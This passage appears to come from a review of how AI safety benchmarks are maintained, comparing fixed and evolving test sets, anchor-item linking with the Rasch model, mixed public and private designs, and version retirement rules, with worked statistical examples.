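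Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) report a more hopeful result in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They ran 20 rounds of a language-understanding task and found that models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary examples. This doesn't contradict the theory, which proves only that progress can stall. But the 26% figure compares two kinds of data after 20 rounds, so it doesn't show how much the rounds after the third contributed.

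Both studies measure whether rounds produce better models, not whether they produce better tests. A new round could fail to improve training and still distinguish between models that score the same on the old items.

### The arguments for and against fixed sets

The main reason to keep a fixed test set is to compare models over time. Researchers can use HELM's copy of the 2022 crowdworkers' attacks to see how models from different years handle the same requests. Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers already use changing tests. Machine-translation contests, for example, use new material every year, and researchers don't compare scores from different years directly. Such contests can identify the best system in a given year, but a regulator who wants to know whether models have become safer since 2024 needs a way to compare results across years.

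Kiela and colleagues want to keep old items. They recommend testing on all previous rounds and on good static sets, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds, and compare this with software testing, where programmers keep old tests when they write new ones. They reason that attackers may concentrate on a model's latest weakness while old weaknesses return unnoticed. Fixed items are good at catching such regressions. Gemini's fall from 0.99 to 0.75 on XSTest is visible only because both models were given the same test. The fall may have a harmless cause, but the developer can use it to decide what to investigate.

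Evolving test sets can produce consistent rankings, which weakens the reproducibility argument for fixed ones. Another laboratory can rerun a fixed list exactly, whereas a generator produces different prompts every time. But when Deniz and colleagues ran their whole safety pipeline three times, the rankings agreed with an average $\tau$ of about 0.93, so most conclusions about which model did better would hold with new prompts. Laboratories can also archive each generated version and publish it later.

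Outside auditing is harder to reconcile with renewing the test set. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that private items leak less and so stay useful longer, but give outsiders less to check. Wong, in *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, sees a related threat to university research. As models become safer and more capable, tests need more dangerous content to challenge them, and organizations may become unwilling to share it. An evolving benchmark could then leave the assessment of models to a few companies and government institutes.

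Human-written items also become more expensive as models improve. Kiela and colleagues estimate that an adversarial language example costs about \$1.00, compared with \$0.50 and \$0.64 for two ordinary datasets, and expect the cost to rise in later rounds. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $r$, each successful attack costs $c/r$ on average. Anthropic's crowdsourced attacks cost about \$1.50 per attempt in 2022. At that price, 1,000 successful attacks would cost about \$4,300 with the 35% success rate of that time and \$300,000 with a 0.5% success rate, not including checks for duplicates or mistakes.

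Kiela and colleagues hope that such items will stay useful for long enough to justify the expense, but nobody has shown that this holds for safety sets. Automatic generation avoids most of the cost, but it loses the variety that a human crowd provides, and the same language model may both write the prompts and judge the answers, as in *AIR-BENCH Live*.

The argument against relying only on a fixed set is that testers need new items to tell apart the causes of decline already described. Wong adds that fixed lists usually consist of single prompts, whereas some attackers spread a harmful request over several steps that each look innocent. This supports adding a different kind of item more than constantly renewing the set, since a fixed set could also include long conversations.

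### Linking two versions with anchor items

Suppose that model A gives unsafe answers to 4% of version 1 of a benchmark. A year later, model B gives them to 7% of version 2. The two versions share some items, called anchor items, and both models fail 3% of those. If each version has 1,000 items and 200 are shared, the failures are:

| | Shared items | Items in one version only | Whole version |
|---|---|---|---|
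| Model A, version 1 | 6 of 200 (3%) | 34 of 800 (4.25%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Model B, version 2 | 6 of 200 (3%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |

The totals are no reason to think A is safer. The models did equally well on the items both answered. The whole gap comes from items that only one of them answered, and version 2 may be harder.

The models aren't necessarily equally safe either. With only six failures each, the 95% margin on the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so B could be three points worse on items like these. B's developer may also have trained on the anchors, which had been in use for a year. And the anchors are all old items, so they can't reveal a weakness specific to the harms added in version 2.

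If the tester trusts the anchors, they can put both versions on one scale. The simplest tool is the Rasch model, which simplifies the two-parameter model from item response theory by giving every item a discrimination of 1. Equal results on the anchors imply equal abilities, so any remaining difference must come from difficulty. Treating each block of 800 items as equally hard throughout, the new items are harder by

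$$\ln\frac{0.08}{0.92} - \ln\frac{0.0425}{0.9575} \approx 0.67,$$

which means that the odds of an unsafe answer are about twice as high. This estimate is only as good as the assumption that the anchors treat both models alike.

Rerunning model A on version 2 would be much more informative. If A also fails about 7%, version 2 is harder and the models look similar. If A still fails only 4%, B is worse on the new items. Unlike students, who can rarely take every version of an exam, a language model can answer every item, so *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models themselves to link groups of items. *AIR-BENCH Live* kept no anchor items, but its 14 models answered both versions, so it could measure the change in difficulty. This method works only if testers can still run the older models unchanged.

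Anchors need to be chosen carefully. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) has a similar problem when comparing translations of a test. For each language, it aligns the scales using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least across languages, then tests each remaining item for a shift in difficulty. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) checks a method of this kind on simulated data, where the researchers know which prompts shift, and counts how many of the 40 chosen anchors are faulty. The method does worst in the simulation when all the shifts go in the same direction. Training on published items would cause this kind of shift by making the old items easier for newer models all at once, so anchors that seem stable relative to one another may still have drifted together.

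Comparing very safe models also requires many anchors (shared items). To have an 80% chance of distinguishing failure rates of 3% and 4%, a tester would need about 5,300 anchors if the models' failures were unrelated. The tester would need fewer if the models tended to fail on the same items, but a few hundred anchors can reveal only large differences.

### Mixed designs

Ulurmak and Kurban propose combining stable anchors with new items that developers can't see, dated releases and regular checks by people. For a safety benchmark, the parts might work like this:

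| Part | At each release | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public fixed items | Stay the same | Regression tests and reproduction by outsiders |
| Private anchors | Mostly stay, with a few replaced | Linking one version to the next |
| New private items | Replace the previous batch | Comparing current models |
| Retired private items | Become public | Audit of past results |

Keeping the anchors private protects them from direct training, and replacing a few at a time leaves enough overlap to link the versions. Outsiders can't inspect the current test, but if retired items are published, they can check whether those prompts were harmful, whether the judge's verdicts were right, and whether a disputed ranking was justified.

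Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, extend a benchmark only when its items are too easy or too hard for the model being tested. They first build a bank of anchor items in each category, including refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal. Nine reference models answer each item 40 times to estimate its difficulty, and an item is kept if at least one of them passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. A new model first answers anchors, whose difficulties stay fixed. If it is too strong or too weak for them, a program looks for items that it passes about half the time. The reference models answer those items too, so that their difficulty can be measured on the same scale as the anchors.

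This makes good use of each answer, but the scale becomes unreliable if a new model is far safer than all the reference models. If its ability is 4 units above that of the best one, an item that the new model passes half the time is one that the best reference model would pass only about 1.8% of the time. The organizers could then learn little from the nine models about how hard the item is, except that it is too hard for them. They would have to add newer reference models, and run the old and new ones on the same items to keep the scale intact.

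Retirement dates prevent people from quoting results long after a version has stopped being useful. Under MLCommons' rules, as Ghosh and colleagues describe them, anyone publishing an AILuminate result must give the version number. Results from a withdrawn version must carry a notice that they are obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. Developers can still use old versions internally, and scientists can publish new results from them if they also report results on the newest version.

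A fixed retirement date is easy to enforce but may come too early or too late, because a test set such as HarmBench can stop separating one company's models while it still separates other companies' models. Organizers could therefore set a latest retirement date and retire the set sooner if the leading models fail too few items to be compared. They would stop using a retired version for headline rankings but could still use its items for regression tests and to judge whether newer models had improved on older ones.
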